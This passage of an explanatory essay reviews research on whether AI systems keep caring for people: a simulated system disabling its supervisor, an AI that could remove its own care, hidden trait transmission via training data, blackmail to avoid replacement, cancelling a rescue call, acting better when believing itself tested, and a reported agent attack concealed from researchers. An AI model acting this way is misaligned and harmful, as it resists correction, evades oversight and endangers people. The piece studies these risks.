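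These guarantees all depend on strong assumptions. People must supply a correct list of what counts as harm, and the child must know what each action leads to. The child's description of the world must include everything relevant to care, which in the water world meant 27 types of situation and action. The veto and the rule for updating it must also be protected from change.

Balogh then built two worlds in which the description was incomplete. In one, two people could ask for water at once, and in the other the water could run out. The old judgements permitted unsafe actions in both. Parents ration care in the same circumstances, when they have several dependants and too few resources. The child failed because its description left out the second person or the remaining supply, not because it chose to sacrifice anyone. A fuller description would fix the failures in these two worlds, but nobody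 can list every relevant circumstance in the real world.

### Would a system keep its care?

The veto also failed to protect the mother. When Balogh let the child switch her off, doing so was the child's best strategy whenever the thanks for serving people was worth less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. With thanks of 3 and a task reward of 6, children trained by a mother who frequently stopped their harmful actions switched her off in all five runs. A system can therefore follow a rule against harming the people it serves and still remove its supervisor, unless the rule also covers the supervisor.

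According to Balogh, Hinton claims that a caring system could switch off its own care but would not want to. A familiar argument for this is that a mother would refuse a pill that would stop her loving her child, because she can foresee what would happen to the child and still loves it when she decides. An AI that put people first should refuse to alter itself for the same reason.

The argument is much weaker for a system in which care is only one weighted term. Suppose removing its care would bring the system 1,000 more units of its own reward and lead it to do 50 units of harm. If it currently gives harm a weight of 10, it counts that harm as a loss of 500, so it would remove its care. The mother is also already attached when someone offers her the pill, so we can't infer from her refusal whether ordinary experience could gradually weaken her attachment without her choosing it.

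Balogh's guarantees assume that nothing can tamper with the veto, so they cannot show whether a system would choose to keep it. Balogh has no general result on this, which leaves open the problem Hinton raised in Tenerife.

### Evidence from language models

Balogh did not test a large language model. For the method to work, such a model would have to recognise from ordinary language who needs help and how each action would affect them. Balogh leaves open whether large language models form such a description internally.

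A caring language model might raise another to care by supplying its training data. Balogh cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which one model picked up a trait of another by training on its outputs, even when these were only strings of numbers. This happened only when the two models shared the same starting model or were already closely matched in behaviour. But other researchers have transmitted harmful tendencies in the same way, and developers who inspected the training data might notice nothing wrong.

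Experiments can test conditional care more directly by changing what a model stands to lose. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where each model managed email and had a goal to pursue. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

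Blackmail nearly disappeared when the company neither threatened to replace the model nor acted against its goal, but either pressure alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the call for help in at least some runs. Instructions not to endanger people reduced harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

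These results fit the objection, since the models' restraint depended on their own situation and not only on what people needed. But the scenarios left the models few other ways to pursue their goals, and some models may have treated the scenarios as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of runs where it stated that it was being tested. This difference is worrying because it suggests that a model may behave better when it believes it is being tested.

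Asking models what they would do can give much more reassuring results. *The PacifAIst Benchmark* (Herrador, 2025) presented eight models with 700 scenarios in which human safety conflicted with an AI's survival, resources or goals. Gemini 2.5 Flash put people first most often, in about 90 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 least often, in about 79 per cent. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two models that blackmailed most often in the simulated office. The two studies posed different dilemmas, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on a model's stated choices.

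Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the percentages do not describe current systems. More recent incidents show that the general problem persists. According to Ma, hundreds of AI agents told to find a way to exploit a software flaw attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and worked together to hide what they had done from researchers. Hinton cited the attack as evidence that these systems care mainly about achieving the goals people give them. But it was a single event with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the agents would have behaved better with less at stake. A proper test on current models would keep the danger to people the same and change only what the model stood to lose by protecting them.
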